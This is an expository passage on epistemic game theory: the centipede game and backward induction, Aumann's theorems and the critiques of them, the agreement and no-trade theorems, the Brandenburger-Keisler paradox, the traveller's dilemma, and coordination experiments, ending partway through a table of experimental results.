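Players who know less than this may not stop. Brandenburger gives an example in a three-move version of the game. If Liz stops at move 3, she gets 4 and Robert gets 3. If she passes, she gets 3 and he gets 6. Liz passes at move 1 because she is certain that Robert will pass at move 2. She thinks he sees an even chance that she will pass again at move 3, in which case he would expect ½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5 from passing, more than the 4 he would get by stopping. But she actually plans to stop at move 3.

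Robert in fact expects Liz to stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2 and her bluff fails. Both players are rational, and each believes that the other is. But Liz thinks Robert may expect her to pass at move 3, which would be a mistake, so she doesn't believe that he is sure of her rationality. The lack of that one level of belief is enough for her to pass at move 1.

### One level too many

Bicchieri also claims, more surprisingly, that players can know too much. Suppose Liz and Robert know only what the table lists for each move. If Liz passes at move 1, Robert can conclude that she didn't know how much he knew. This doesn't affect his reasons for stopping, because he still knows that she will be rational at move 3 and that she will know he will be rational at move 4.

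Suppose Robert also knows that Liz is rational at move 1, along with everything in the bottom row of the table. He can then work out that she will stop. If she passes instead, something he thought he knew must be false, but he can't tell what. As Pacuit and Roy point out in lecture slides about a similar game, she may have made a mistake, or she may have been wrong about what he believes or whether he is rational.

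If Robert thinks Liz tends to make mistakes, he should consider passing. He gets 3 if she stops at move 3 and 6 if she passes and he stops at move 4, so he does better on average by passing if the chance that she will pass again is above one in three. Liz can work this out before she moves. If she thinks the chance that Robert will pass is above one in three, she should pass, since she can then stop at move 3 and take 4. Janssen concludes from Bicchieri's argument that we can't say what is rational for Liz at the start without a theory of how Robert should revise his beliefs.

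Common knowledge of rationality includes the extra level and all the levels above it. It implies that the game never reaches move 2, yet the backward induction argument depends on what Robert would do there. In *Self-refuting theories of strategic interaction* (1989), Bicchieri derived a contradiction from the assumptions that players are rational and have common knowledge of the theory of the game. She thought this might help explain why players depart from equilibrium.

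Several other theorists raised related objections at about the same time. Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after someone had departed from it. Anyone who sees a departure must decide what kind of player made it, so a theory of rational play also has to describe irrational players.

In 1989, Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden accepted that players in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma could start with common belief in each other's rationality. But they argued that this wasn't enough for backward induction, because the players can't assume that this belief would survive a surprising move. Philip Reny argued in 1992 that in games like the centipede the belief could not survive such a move, so players can't have common belief in rationality at every move.

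Bicchieri's objection is the most far-reaching of these because she found a contradiction in the theory itself. Pettit and Sugden hold that the players' initial beliefs are consistent but don't imply backward induction.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1994, journal version 1995) proved in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. He used the partition model, with a strategy for each player in every state. A strategy covers all of a player's moves, including those the game never reaches. A player is rational in his sense only if she never knows, at any of her moves, that a different choice would give her a higher payoff from that point on.

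In the centipede game, a rational Robert must plan to stop at move 4. This is common knowledge, so Liz knows it and must plan to stop at move 3. Robert knows that, so he plans to stop at move 2, and Liz therefore stops at move 1.

The players need all this knowledge only at the start of the game. If Liz passes, nobody has to know at move 2 that she is rational, so there is no contradiction. Aumann called such knowledge an ideal condition "rarely met in practice" and compared it to the ideal gas of physics.

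*Counterfactuals in wonderland* (Samet, 2005) mocks what Aumann's definition assumes. Liz stops because she knows that Robert would follow backward induction if she passed, even though her passing would violate the assumption that led him to it. In the model, common knowledge of rationality can therefore fail at one move and be fully restored at the next. Samet compares this to Humpty Dumpty, who is sure that he will never fall off his wall but says that if he did, the King's horses and men would pick him up again in a minute.

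In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge*, Binmore objects that a player has a reason to stop only if she has a view of what would happen if she passed. If Liz passed, she would be acting irrationally according to the theory, and Robert would be foolish to ignore this evidence about her. Aumann insisted that his theorem had no implications for what players would do after a departure from backward induction. Binmore replies that, in that case, the theorem can't explain why it is rational for Liz to stop.

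### A proof without hypothetical moves

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, tried to avoid this dispute with a theorem that requires players to be rational only at the moves the game actually reaches. If their rationality at those moves is common knowledge at the start, Liz still stops at once. We can prove this for four moves as follows.

1. Suppose that the game gets to move 4. Robert is rational, so he stops and Liz gets 3. She knew this when she passed at move 3, where she could have taken 4. Since that would have been irrational, the game never gets to move 4.
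2. Both players can work this out. Suppose now that the game gets to move 3. Robert knew when he passed at move 2 that Liz would stop at move 3, leaving him with 3 when he could have taken 4. The game therefore never gets to move 3 either.
3. If Liz passed at move 1, she would know in the same way that Robert would stop at move 2, leaving her with 1 when she could have taken 2. She therefore stops.

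Each step compares what a player gets by passing with what the rules would have given them for stopping, so we don't need to know what anyone would do at a move that never happens.

The theorem depends on judging players by what they know when they move. Aumann gives a three-move example in which both players pass at their first moves, even though it is common knowledge that they are rational when judged by what they know at the start. He also notes that the theorem doesn't extend to every game in which players take turns.

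The proof doesn't fully answer Binmore. It shows that Liz can't pass if everyone's rationality is common knowledge, but not that she would do worse by passing. For the three-move version, Binmore describes a second equilibrium in which Liz stops at once and Robert would pass at move 2 with probability 1/3. Passing would then be worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2 to her, the same as stopping, so it would be just as rational for her to pass, although she doesn't. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality gives us no reason to reject this equilibrium.

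### What would happen if she passed?

At a round table in 1998, Aumann said that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker disagreed, though the two appeared to be using the same definitions. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* showed that both were right, because they meant different things by saying that a player would be rational if the game reached a certain move.

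Suppose Liz and Robert play a game with three moves. Liz has the first and third moves, Robert has the second, and each move is a choice between stopping the game and passing. This time they always get the same amount. Stopping at move 1 pays each of them 2, stopping at move 2 pays 1, stopping at move 3 pays nothing, and never stopping pays 3. Backward induction leads both to pass every time.

Aumann judges Robert's plan for move 2 by what Robert knows at the start. Robert knows that Liz would be rational at move 3 and would pass, so he must plan to pass as well. Liz knows this, so she passes at move 1 and they get 3 each.

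On Stalnaker's reading, we ask what Robert would believe in the situation most like the actual one in which Liz has passed at move 1. Suppose everyone actually expects her to stop. If she passed, Robert might think that she was acting irrationally and would stop at move 3, where they would get nothing. It would then be rational for him to stop at move 2. Liz knows he would, so she is right to stop at move 1 and take 2. Both players would be rational at every move, and this can be common knowledge, but they miss the result that is best for both.

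Halpern built a model that covers both readings. For each state and move, a function picks the closest state in which the game reaches that move. Aumann's theorem holds if we add a condition that, roughly, keeps a player from considering more strategies possible for the other player's remaining moves than he did before. Without this condition, a surprising move can make Robert think that Liz may behave differently later, and backward induction can fail.

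Aumann's reading is consistent, and it suits someone who wants to know what follows from the players' initial knowledge. Stalnaker's reading seems better for Liz, who is deciding what to do and needs to consider how Robert would actually respond if she passed. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), Stalnaker argued that whether a choice is rational depends on both what players believe and how they would revise those beliefs after a surprise.

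### A contradiction without common knowledge

Bicchieri thought that players could avoid the contradiction if they had only the minimum knowledge that backward induction requires. Martin Dufwenberg and Johan Lindén replied in 1996 that even these minimal beliefs lead to a contradiction.

This can happen in the original centipede. With the knowledge in the bottom row of the table of what each player must know, Liz can work out that Robert will stop at move 2. Suppose that she passes by mistake and he passes too. She now has to give up a belief, perhaps that he is rational or perhaps that he knew what she thought he knew. Her reason for stopping at move 3 is that he will be rational at move 4, so if she now doubts his rationality, she loses that reason, even though his rationality was never common knowledge.

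Dufwenberg and Lindén concluded that common knowledge did not cause the problem. A description of players' beliefs must include how the players would revise them. A theory that leaves this out gives no prediction about what happens after a surprise, so they did not think the contradictions made it plausible that players would depart from equilibrium.

Bicchieri proposed two solutions. One was to give players different knowledge at different moves, so that at move 3 Liz would know only what the table lists for that move, and nothing about why Robert should have stopped earlier. The other drew on the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors's work on belief revision, so Bicchieri had already seen that players need some way to handle surprises. Dufwenberg and Lindén objected to her view that players with minimal knowledge don't need one.

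The first solution works best if four different people make the four moves. Suppose Liz moves first, followed by Robert, Cathy and Mark. If Liz passes, Robert learns something about her but nothing about Cathy or Mark, so he can still expect Cathy to be rational and to know that Mark will be. But when Liz and Robert each move twice, a surprising move is evidence about someone who will move again.

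Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, assumed that each player moves only once. They showed that players then need only what they call forward knowledge of rationality. The last player must be rational, the one before must be rational and know this about the last, and so on back to the first. Nobody has to know whether the earlier players were rational. If Rᵢ means that player i is rational and Kᵢ that player i knows what follows, the condition for four players who move in turn is

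R₁ ∧ K₁(R₂ ∧ K₂(R₃ ∧ K₃R₄)).

They proved in Aumann's framework that no weaker condition about knowledge and rationality guarantees backward induction in all games with the same order of moves. They suggest that the contradictions others found come from knowledge about earlier moves. This supports Bicchieri's view that the extra knowledge does not help the argument.

Balkenborg and Winter consider the restriction to one move per player unimportant in their analysis. The restriction matters more if players revise their beliefs after a surprising move. Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, therefore proposes a theory that leads to backward induction when every player moves only once, but not necessarily when a player moves more than once.

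### How should Robert revise his beliefs?

Ben-Porath (1997) studied players who start with common certainty of rationality, meaning common belief with probability 1 that everyone is rational, but who can believe anything after a surprise. Dekel and Gul describe how to find the strategies that remain possible. First we delete every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that never does better than some other strategy and sometimes does worse. Then we keep deleting strictly dominated strategies until no strictly dominated ones remain.

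For the original centipede with four moves, this works as follows.

1. Robert will not plan to pass at both his moves. He never does worse by passing at move 2 and stopping at move 4, and he does better if the game gets to move 4.
2. Liz will then not plan to pass at both her moves either. If she stops at move 1 with probability 1/4 and at move 3 otherwise, she can expect 1.25 if Robert stops at move 2 and 3.5 if he passes. Passing twice would give her only 1 or 3.
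3. We can't delete anything else. Robert may still plan to pass at move 2, because his plan makes no difference to his payoff if Liz stops at move 1.

Common certainty of rationality therefore allows the game to end at move 1, 2 or 3. Suppose Robert is certain that Liz will stop at once. If she passes, he will conclude that she is likely to pass again, so he plans to pass too. Liz expects this, so she passes. Both are rational, and up to that point neither has held a false belief about the other's rationality.

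This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorems, which assume knowledge rather than certainty. Robert was certain that Liz would stop, but he was wrong. If he had known that she would stop, she would have stopped, and he couldn't have been surprised. Dekel and Gul consider common certainty the most natural assumption for games in which players take turns.

They also trace the backward induction paradox to a more general error. When Liz considers doing something other than what a theory predicts, she can't expect all the theory's assumptions about her behaviour to remain true. The same error occurs in the argument that two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate because they will both make the same choice. A player who considers cooperating can't assume that the other will change his choice to match.

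Clausing (2004), in *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information*, likewise found that players may not follow backward induction even if they start with true common belief in each other's rationality. They are guaranteed to follow it only under a further condition on what they would believe about later moves after a surprise.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) proposed a stricter rule for revising beliefs. A player strongly believes something if she believes it at the start and keeps believing it unless what she sees rules it out. Suppose Robert strongly believes that Liz is rational, and also strongly believes that she is both rational and certain of his rationality. If she passes at move 1, he can explain this without giving up either belief. She may be rational, certain that he will stop at move 4, and hoping that he will pass at move 2 so that she can stop at move 3.

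If he accepts this explanation, he should stop at move 2 and take 4. If Liz is certain that he reasons this way, she can predict this, so she stops at move 1. Robert can find out that he was wrong to expect her to stop at once and still believe that she would stop at move 3. When players revise their beliefs this way, the extra levels of belief no longer undermine the argument. Battigalli and Siniscalchi give conditions based on strong belief that lead to the backward induction outcome in almost all games in which players can see every earlier move.

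Robert might instead doubt Liz's preferences, not her rationality. Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, studied players who always believe that their opponents are acting optimally, and who change their beliefs about their opponents' preferences as little as they can. If Liz passes, Robert might conclude that she would rather he stopped at move 2 than stop at move 1 herself, perhaps because their combined payoff is then higher. But he has no reason to change his mind about what she prefers at move 3, so he still expects her to stop there.

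These rules are all consistent, but they lead to different predictions. If Robert thinks that Liz misunderstood his plans, he should stop. If he thinks that she doesn't understand the game or likes to take risks, he may do better by passing. Defining rationality as maximising expected payoff doesn't settle which explanation he should believe. Under Battigalli and Siniscalchi's rule, he looks for the most rational explanation available. This is sensible if he has strong grounds for thinking that Liz is rational, but less convincing if he knows little about her and her move is his best evidence.

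### What is settled

The validity of Aumann's theorem is no longer in doubt. Vestergaard, Lescanne and Ono (2006) verified it in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They trace its validity partly to the principle that whatever someone knows is true. Beliefs can be false, even when held with certainty, so the theorem does not conflict with the cases in which players with common certainty of rationality pass.

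Bicchieri was right that backward induction doesn't require common knowledge of rationality, and that knowing more can give a player expectations that another player's move might contradict. But more knowledge need not undo the argument. Under Battigalli and Siniscalchi's rule, Robert still stops at move 2, and Dufwenberg and Lindén's objection shows that some such rule is needed even when players know less.

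Theorists still disagree about which rule rational players should follow and how much additional theorems can help. Binmore thinks the mathematics is rarely the difficulty, because the dispute is almost always about whether someone has chosen the right model. Others no longer treat the players' knowledge as fixed. In *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026), players don't have common knowledge of rationality, and what they choose to reveal to each other can create differences in what they know.

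## What other paradoxes follow from unlimited knowledge?

In the centipede game, players who know a great deal about each other face a paradox when someone makes a move that contradicts what they knew. Other paradoxes arise without such a move. Common knowledge can imply things that seem plainly false of real people. A theory in which players can think about all of each other's beliefs can contradict itself. Players can also earn less because they know more about each other.

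### Why rational people can't openly disagree

Aumann's 1976 paper used its definition of common knowledge to prove a theorem about disagreement. Suppose Liz and Robert have a common prior, so their probabilities can differ only because they have learned different things. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. The proof uses the partition model.

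1. Collect every state reachable from the true one. If it is common knowledge that Robert gives the event probability r, he gives it probability r in all these states.
2. The collection consists of whole cells of Robert's partition. In each cell, the event has a share r of the cell's probability, so it has a share r of the whole collection's probability.
3. By the same reasoning, if Liz's probability is l, the event has a share l of the collection's probability. Both are shares of the same total, so r = l.

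Common knowledge is essential here. The shopping day has four equally likely quarters. Robert knows only whether noon has passed, and Liz knows only whether the coffee bar is open. Suppose a pianist plays upstairs in the first and last quarters, and neither of them can hear her.

| Quarter | Is the pianist playing? | Robert's probability that she is | Liz's probability that she is |
|---|---|---|---|
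| First | Yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Third | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Fourth | Yes | 1/2 | 1 |

In the first quarter, Liz and Robert know each other's probabilities, yet they disagree. They can disagree because Liz's probability of 1/3 is not common knowledge. Liz can't rule out that they are in the third quarter. If they were, Robert couldn't rule out the fourth, where her probability would be 1.

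The disagreement disappears if they talk. When Liz says "one third", Robert learns that it isn't the fourth quarter. If it were the third, he would now be certain that the pianist wasn't playing. He instead says "still one half", so Liz rules out the third quarter and changes her probability to one half too. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such conversations always end in agreement if the number of states is finite.

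Yet people often still disagree after hearing each other's views. Critics of the theorem mostly blame its assumption of a common prior. Dekel and Gul point out that justifying a model that everyone knows doesn't show that the players ever had prior probabilities over its states. Joseph Halpern and Willemien Kets offer another explanation, that people with a common prior can still disagree because they interpret the same words differently.

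However, slight departures from the assumptions don't explain large disagreements. Monderer and Samet showed that people's probabilities must still be close if those probabilities are common p-belief for p close to 1. Ziv Hellman proved a similar result for people whose priors are nearly the same. If two people remain far apart after a long and honest conversation, they must have started from quite different priors or must doubt each other's reasoning.

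### Why they wouldn't bet either

The economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey applied similar reasoning to markets in 1982. They considered traders who share a prior and had no reason to trade before they received private information. They proved that if it is common knowledge that all the traders are willing to trade, the new information can't give them a reason to do so, because someone's willingness to sell is evidence about what the goods are worth.

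Suppose that in the first quarter of the day, Liz considers charging Robert 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the pianist is playing. By their own probabilities, the ticket is worth about 33 cents to her and 50 cents to him, so both seem to gain. But each must also consider when the other would agree to the sale.

1. In the fourth quarter, Liz would know that the ticket was worth $1, so she wouldn't sell.
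2. In the afternoon, Robert could therefore buy the ticket only in the third quarter, when it is worthless. He would refuse to buy it after noon.
3. Liz can therefore sell only in the morning, when the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. She would lose 10 cents on average by selling it for 40, so she refuses.

A higher price doesn't help. Liz refuses any price below 50 cents, Robert refuses any price above it, and neither gains at exactly 50 cents.

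Real markets seem to contain a lot of speculation. The theorem allows trading for other reasons, such as to raise cash or insure against a loss. But if two people trade only because each expects to profit at the other's expense, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. Yossi Feinberg showed in 2000 that, under suitable conditions, people have a common prior exactly when it can never be common knowledge that everyone expects to gain from a bet between them.

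### A belief that Ann can't have

The agreement and no-trade theorems are surprising but consistent. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found an actual contradiction in the idea that players can have every possible belief about each other. It comes from this sentence:

*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

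Here, an assumption is a person's strongest belief, one that implies all their other beliefs. If the sentence is true, does Ann believe that Bob's assumption is wrong?

- **Suppose she does.** She thinks Bob assumes that she has this belief. She does have it, so in her view his assumption is right. She therefore doesn't believe that it is wrong.
- **Suppose she doesn't.** She thinks Bob assumes that she has a belief which she doesn't have. In her view, his assumption is therefore wrong, so she does believe that it is wrong.

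Either answer leads to a contradiction, so Ann can't have the belief that the sentence describes.

Brandenburger and Keisler also give a formal version that doesn't rely on Ann's beliefs about her own beliefs. Each player can be in various states of mind, and each state considers some of the other player's states possible. A state believes a statement if the statement is true in every state it considers possible. It assumes the statement if, in addition, it considers possible every state in which the statement is true. Write Pₐ(x, y) if Ann's state x considers Bob's state y possible, and P_b(y, x) if y considers x possible. "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" then becomes

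D(x) = for every y, if Pₐ(x, y), then not P_b(y, x).

D(x) means that Bob rules out Ann's actual state, x, in every state of his that she considers possible. Suppose that in state x, Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of Bob's that she considers possible, he considers x possible exactly when D(x) is true. If D(x) is true, he considers x possible in these states, but D(x) means that he rules it out. If D(x) is false, he rules x out in all of them, but then D(x) is true.

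So no model contains every belief that players could express in first-order logic, the standard language of mathematics. Any model has a "hole", a statement that is true of one player in some state but that the other can never assume. Some holes arise because there are too many possible beliefs. If Bob has three possible states, there are seven non-empty sets of states that Ann might assume, so she needs at least seven states. Bob then needs 127 states to cover every set of hers, and so on. Infinitely many states don't help, because any set has more subsets than members. Limiting players to beliefs they can put into words avoids this problem, since a language with finitely many symbols has no more sentences than there are whole numbers, but the contradiction about Ann and Bob still leaves a hole.

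This matters because theorists sometimes need a model with a wide range of beliefs. In the three-move game, Liz and Robert could get 3 each by always passing, but they got only 2 each when Robert would have taken a pass by Liz as a sign of irrationality. Brandenburger points out that Robert has no better explanation if the model contains no possible Liz who expects him to pass. If the model includes such a Liz, Robert can conclude that she gave up a sure 2 because she hoped for 3, and he should pass too. Battigalli and Siniscalchi used a model that was complete in a limited sense to ensure that such explanations were available.

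The impossibility theorem doesn't invalidate their work, because the players in their model can't form every belief that first-order logic can express. Brandenburger and Keisler showed that complete models exist if the players' language has no word for "not". They also exist if players need only be able to believe each statement, not assume it, or if only one of the two players has to have every possible belief about the other. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether any language can express rationality and the usual conditions for solving games without producing the contradiction.

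Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, treat the contradiction as one case of a general pattern and extend it to any number of players. The contradiction resembles Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, which contains itself if and only if it doesn't.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares Ann's problem with G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe it". Moore's sentence can be true, but nobody who is aware of their own beliefs can consistently believe it. Ann's problem doesn't depend on such self-awareness. It arises whenever both players' beliefs are consistent.

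### Rationality and the liar

The liar paradox arises from a sentence like "This sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it isn't. The philosopher Robert Koons argues that a similar paradox underlies several puzzles about strategic rationality.

Suppose Liz offers Robert a choice between box A, which is empty, and box B, which contains $100. She promises him a $1,000 bonus if he chooses irrationally. It is common knowledge that both reason perfectly and that she keeps her promises. If taking box A would be irrational, it would earn him $1,000 instead of $100, so it would be rational. If taking box A would not be irrational, it would earn him nothing, while box B would earn him at least $100, so taking box A would be irrational.

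Koons finds the same kind of circle in games about reputation. In Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox, a chain faces new competitors in one town after another. A price war against the first competitor loses money, so it is worthwhile only if it deters later ones. Roughly, if a price war would be irrational, competitors who saw one would think the chain reckless and stay away, which would make the price war rational. But if a price war would be rational, competitors would learn nothing unusual about the chain from seeing one and wouldn't stay away, so the price war would be irrational.

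In *Doxic paradoxes and reputation effects in iterated games* (1992), a chapter of his book, Koons accepts that probabilities can break the circle. The chain can start price wars at random, at a frequency that keeps competitors unsure what to expect. But he argues that such solutions are not satisfactory in general.

Koons's dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), concludes that game theorists rely on principles of rationality that are inconsistent as they usually state them. He resolves the paradox by letting words like "true" and "justifiable" have different meanings at different levels. Taking the empty box is irrational by a first standard, which ignores the bonus, so Liz pays the $1,000, but it is rational by a second standard, which counts the bonus. The contradiction disappears because "irrational" in Liz's promise refers only to the first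 standard. *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (Gaifman 1999) instead proposes a principle that rules out this kind of circular reasoning.

Koons (1989) proposed a definition of mutual, or common, belief for people with limited minds, which doesn't require them to see every logical consequence of what they believe. The theory behind it runs into a related problem, the paradox of the knower, which concerns the sentence "Nobody knows this sentence". If anyone knew it, it would be true, so nobody would know it. This proves that nobody knows the sentence, so we seem to know it after all. Koons argued that the paradox wasn't a defect of his definition.

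Not every paradox of rationality needs such a remedy. Dekel and Gul discuss one by Giacomo Bonanno, in which an agent chooses between $100 and an empty envelope. If he is rational, he doesn't take the envelope. In elementary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so it is true that if he takes the envelope, he gets at least $1,000. Taking the $100 then seems irrational too. The argument still assumes that he is rational when he takes the envelope, which is the same error they found behind the backward induction paradox. Avoiding this error doesn't help Robert with his two boxes, because his bonus depends on whether his choice is rational.

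### The traveller's dilemma

The economist Kaushik Basu published a game in 1994 in which the theory is consistent but its advice seems terrible. An airline has damaged identical souvenirs belonging to two travellers, and its manager doesn't know what they cost. Each traveller separately claims a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, both get that amount. Otherwise the traveller who claimed less gets the lower claim plus $2, and the other gets the lower claim minus $2.

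If both travellers claim $100, each gets $100. But a traveller who claims $99 instead gets $101, as Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013) explains. The other can work this out and claim $99 too, so claiming $98 is better, and so on down to $2.

A rational traveller never claims 100. If the highest amount she thinks the other might claim is above 2, claiming one dollar less than that amount is better than claiming that amount or more. This rules out 100 in the first round, 99 in the second, and every amount above 2 after 98 rounds. Mutual knowledge of rationality of order 97 is therefore enough to reduce both claims to 2. Common knowledge of rationality rules out everything except the lowest claim here, although it didn't rule out the worse option in Hi-Lo.

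Travellers who know less do far better. Suppose Liz and Robert are both rational, but neither knows that the other is, and each thinks the other is equally likely to claim any amount from $2 to $100. Raising a claim from c to c + 1 dollars changes the expected payoff by (96 − c)/99 dollars, so the best claims are $96 and $97. Each will claim one of these amounts and get at least $94.

In Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu reports that most people claim 100 or close to it. *On Rationality in The Traveler's Dilemma* (Moro, Auday and Tohmé, 2018) reports that experts in game theory also behave as he suggested. The size of the reward and penalty matters, though. If they are R dollars instead of 2, the best reply to a random claim is 100 − 2R or 101 − 2R, as long as these are allowed. With R = 40, Liz should claim 20 or 21. Common knowledge of rationality leads to a claim of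 2 in both cases, so it can't explain why people would claim less when the penalty is larger.

*Ten little treasures of game theory and ten intuitive contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) reports this kind of effect in games that people played only once. In each of ten games, behaviour was close to equilibrium with one set of payoffs and far from it with another. One was the traveller's dilemma, in which claims were much lower when the penalty was large.

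Basu thinks the intuition in favour of high claims is right. According to Scientific American, he compares common knowledge of rationality to the set of everything, which mathematicians took for granted until it led to contradictions, and he expects game theorists to give up their assumption too. The comparison fits Brandenburger and Keisler's result better than his own game, because two travellers can both claim 2, and expect each other to, without contradiction. The game shows that common knowledge of rationality describes people poorly and can be bad for those who have it, but it doesn't show that the idea is incoherent.

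According to Science News' *Traveler's Dilemma*, David Wolpert and his colleagues have another explanation, which is that people adopt different personas in different circumstances. A traveller known for not caring about a dollar or two gives the other traveller a reason to claim a high amount, and both end up richer.

### A two-year lease

A reputation can also help when players meet repeatedly. Suppose the two café owners choose only between a high and a medium price. Each earns 6 a week if both prices are high and 4 if both are medium. If only one owner charges a medium price, that owner earns 8 and the other earns 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a medium price still dominates a high one even though both owners would earn more if both charged a high price.

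Suppose both leases end after 104 weeks, and each owner sees the other's price at the end of every week. If their rationality is common knowledge, backward induction from the last week leads both to charge a medium price every week. Each then earns 416 in total instead of the 624 they could have had.

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 how a small doubt can change this. Suppose the second owner thinks there is a small chance e that the first plays tit for tat, starting with a high price and then charging whatever he charged the week before. Assume the worst case for him, in which she always charges a medium price if she isn't playing tit for tat. With n weeks to go, he compares two plans.

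| His plan | His total if she plays tit for tat | His total if she always charges a medium price |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge a medium price | 4n + 4 | 4n |
| Charge a high price until she doesn't, but a medium price in the last week | 6n + 2 | 4n − 2 |

Starting with a high price gains him 2n − 2 in the first case and loses him 2 in the second, so it is worthwhile on average if n is greater than 1/e. With a two-year lease, a doubt of 1 percent is therefore enough.

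The first owner may be perfectly rational, but she now has a reason to act as if she played tit for tat. If she charges a medium price in the first week, she earns 8 that week, but he learns that she doesn't play tit for tat, and after that they each earn only 4 a week. She earns more by keeping her price high for as long as he does, provided this lasts at least three weeks. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of weeks in which either player fails to cooperate has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game they cooperate almost all the time.

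The kind of doubt matters, because he has no reason to keep his own price high if he instead suspects that she might charge a high price no matter what he does.

Experiments suggest that this doesn't fully explain why people cooperate. In *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) studied a version of the game in which one player moves first in each round. To leave no room for building a reputation, they showed first movers how their opponents had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperation increased. First movers trusted opponents with cooperative histories more, but didn't trust those with bad histories less.

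Doubt about when the game ends can have a similar effect. Abraham Neyman proved in 1999 that players can cooperate even if they almost certainly know the exact number of rounds, and know to a high order that they both know it. Each step back from the last round requires one more order of knowledge about when that round is. If the players' knowledge stops at some order, the argument can stop too, and they can cooperate in the earlier rounds. The lack of common knowledge about the last round helps these players, whereas in the mail game the lack of common knowledge about the weather kept Liz and Robert apart.

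### Why information can hurt

A person who makes a decision alone can't expect to lose by getting free information. Suppose Robert is deciding whether to go to the beach by himself. Going gets him 1 if the weather is fine and −2 if it is bad, and the two are equally likely. Without a forecast, he stays at home and gets 0. With a perfect forecast, he goes only when the weather is fine and gets 0.5 on average. Even a useless forecast wouldn't make him worse off, because he could ignore it.

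In a game, players react to what they think the others know. Suppose Liz and Robert hold the only two tickets in a raffle for $100. Both dislike risk, so before the draw they would agree to split the prize. If they both hear who won before they have agreed, the winner will refuse. Before the draw, both would therefore prefer that neither hear the result until they have agreed. The loser can't undo the harm by ignoring the news, because the winner won't ignore it. The confirmations in the mail game do harm in the same way, because Liz can't credibly promise to disregard them.

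Having more options can hurt for the same reason. Brandenburger notes that a player may gain by discarding some of her strategies. In the traveller's dilemma, suppose Liz lets Robert see that she has torn up every claim form except the one for $100. His best reply is $99, so he gets $101 and she gets $97, instead of $2 each.

Information can't hurt a player in this way if nobody else suspects she has it. If Robert thought that Liz chose her claim at random, he would claim 96 or 97, and she would profit by working this out. She would lose that advantage only if he realised that she could work it out.

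## How deep do people reason when they have to coordinate?

Many of the paradoxes require players who can follow each other's reasoning for dozens of steps. In the mail game, the argument that Liz should stay at home when her screen shows 17 requires her to have beliefs about rationality up to order 33. Experimenters have measured how many steps people take, and whether a public announcement affects them more than private messages do.

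### The butcher and the baker

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), by Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker, reports the best-known experiments on levels of knowledge. The four experiments had 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Pairs of participants played a butcher and a baker online. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit. They could earn more if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made buns, but only on days when the price of hot dogs was high.

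The experimenters varied what a player knew about the other player. The table is written from the baker's point of view and lists how many players tried to work together. It gives Thomas's figures first, from Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), and then Pinker's, from a 2016 talk described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*.

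| What the baker knows | Thomas | Pinker |
|---|---|---|
| Private: the price is high | about 15% | about 10% |
| Second-order: the butcher knows it too | about 50% for this level and the next | just under half for this level and the next |
| Third-order: the butcher knows that she knows it | | |
| Common: a loudspeaker told them both | about 85% | about 90% |

A baker with second-order knowledge is unlikely to succeed if she tries to work with the butcher. He knows the price but doesn't know that she knows it, so he has only private knowledge, and at most 15 percent of people with private knowledge try to work together. Yet about half of the players in the baker's position try. They seem to consider only that the butcher knows the price, and not what he expects them to do.

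*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) highlights two other results from this line of research. People had trouble telling the different orders of shared knowledge apart, and changing the payoffs did not change how often they tried to coordinate. The second result is hard to explain with any theory in which players weigh the odds, because a player who stands to lose more should want to be surer of her partner.

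### Counting the steps

The market game shows how people act on a level of knowledge described to them. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality*, measured how many steps of reasoning people take unprompted, using games for four players in a ring. For each of the first three players, the payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. The fourth player has a dominant strategy. In a second game, only the fourth player's payoffs change, so that a different strategy is dominant.

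A rational player in the fourth seat switches strategies between the two games. A player in the third seat has a reason to switch only if she believes that the fourth player is rational. In the second seat, she must also believe that the third player believes this, and the first seat requires one more order of belief. According to Kneeland's *Supplement to “Identifying Higher-Order Rationality”* (2015), each subject played both games from every seat, for eight games in all. A subject's depth is the number of seats in which she switches strategies between the games.

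| What the subject's choices show | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| She is rational | 93% |
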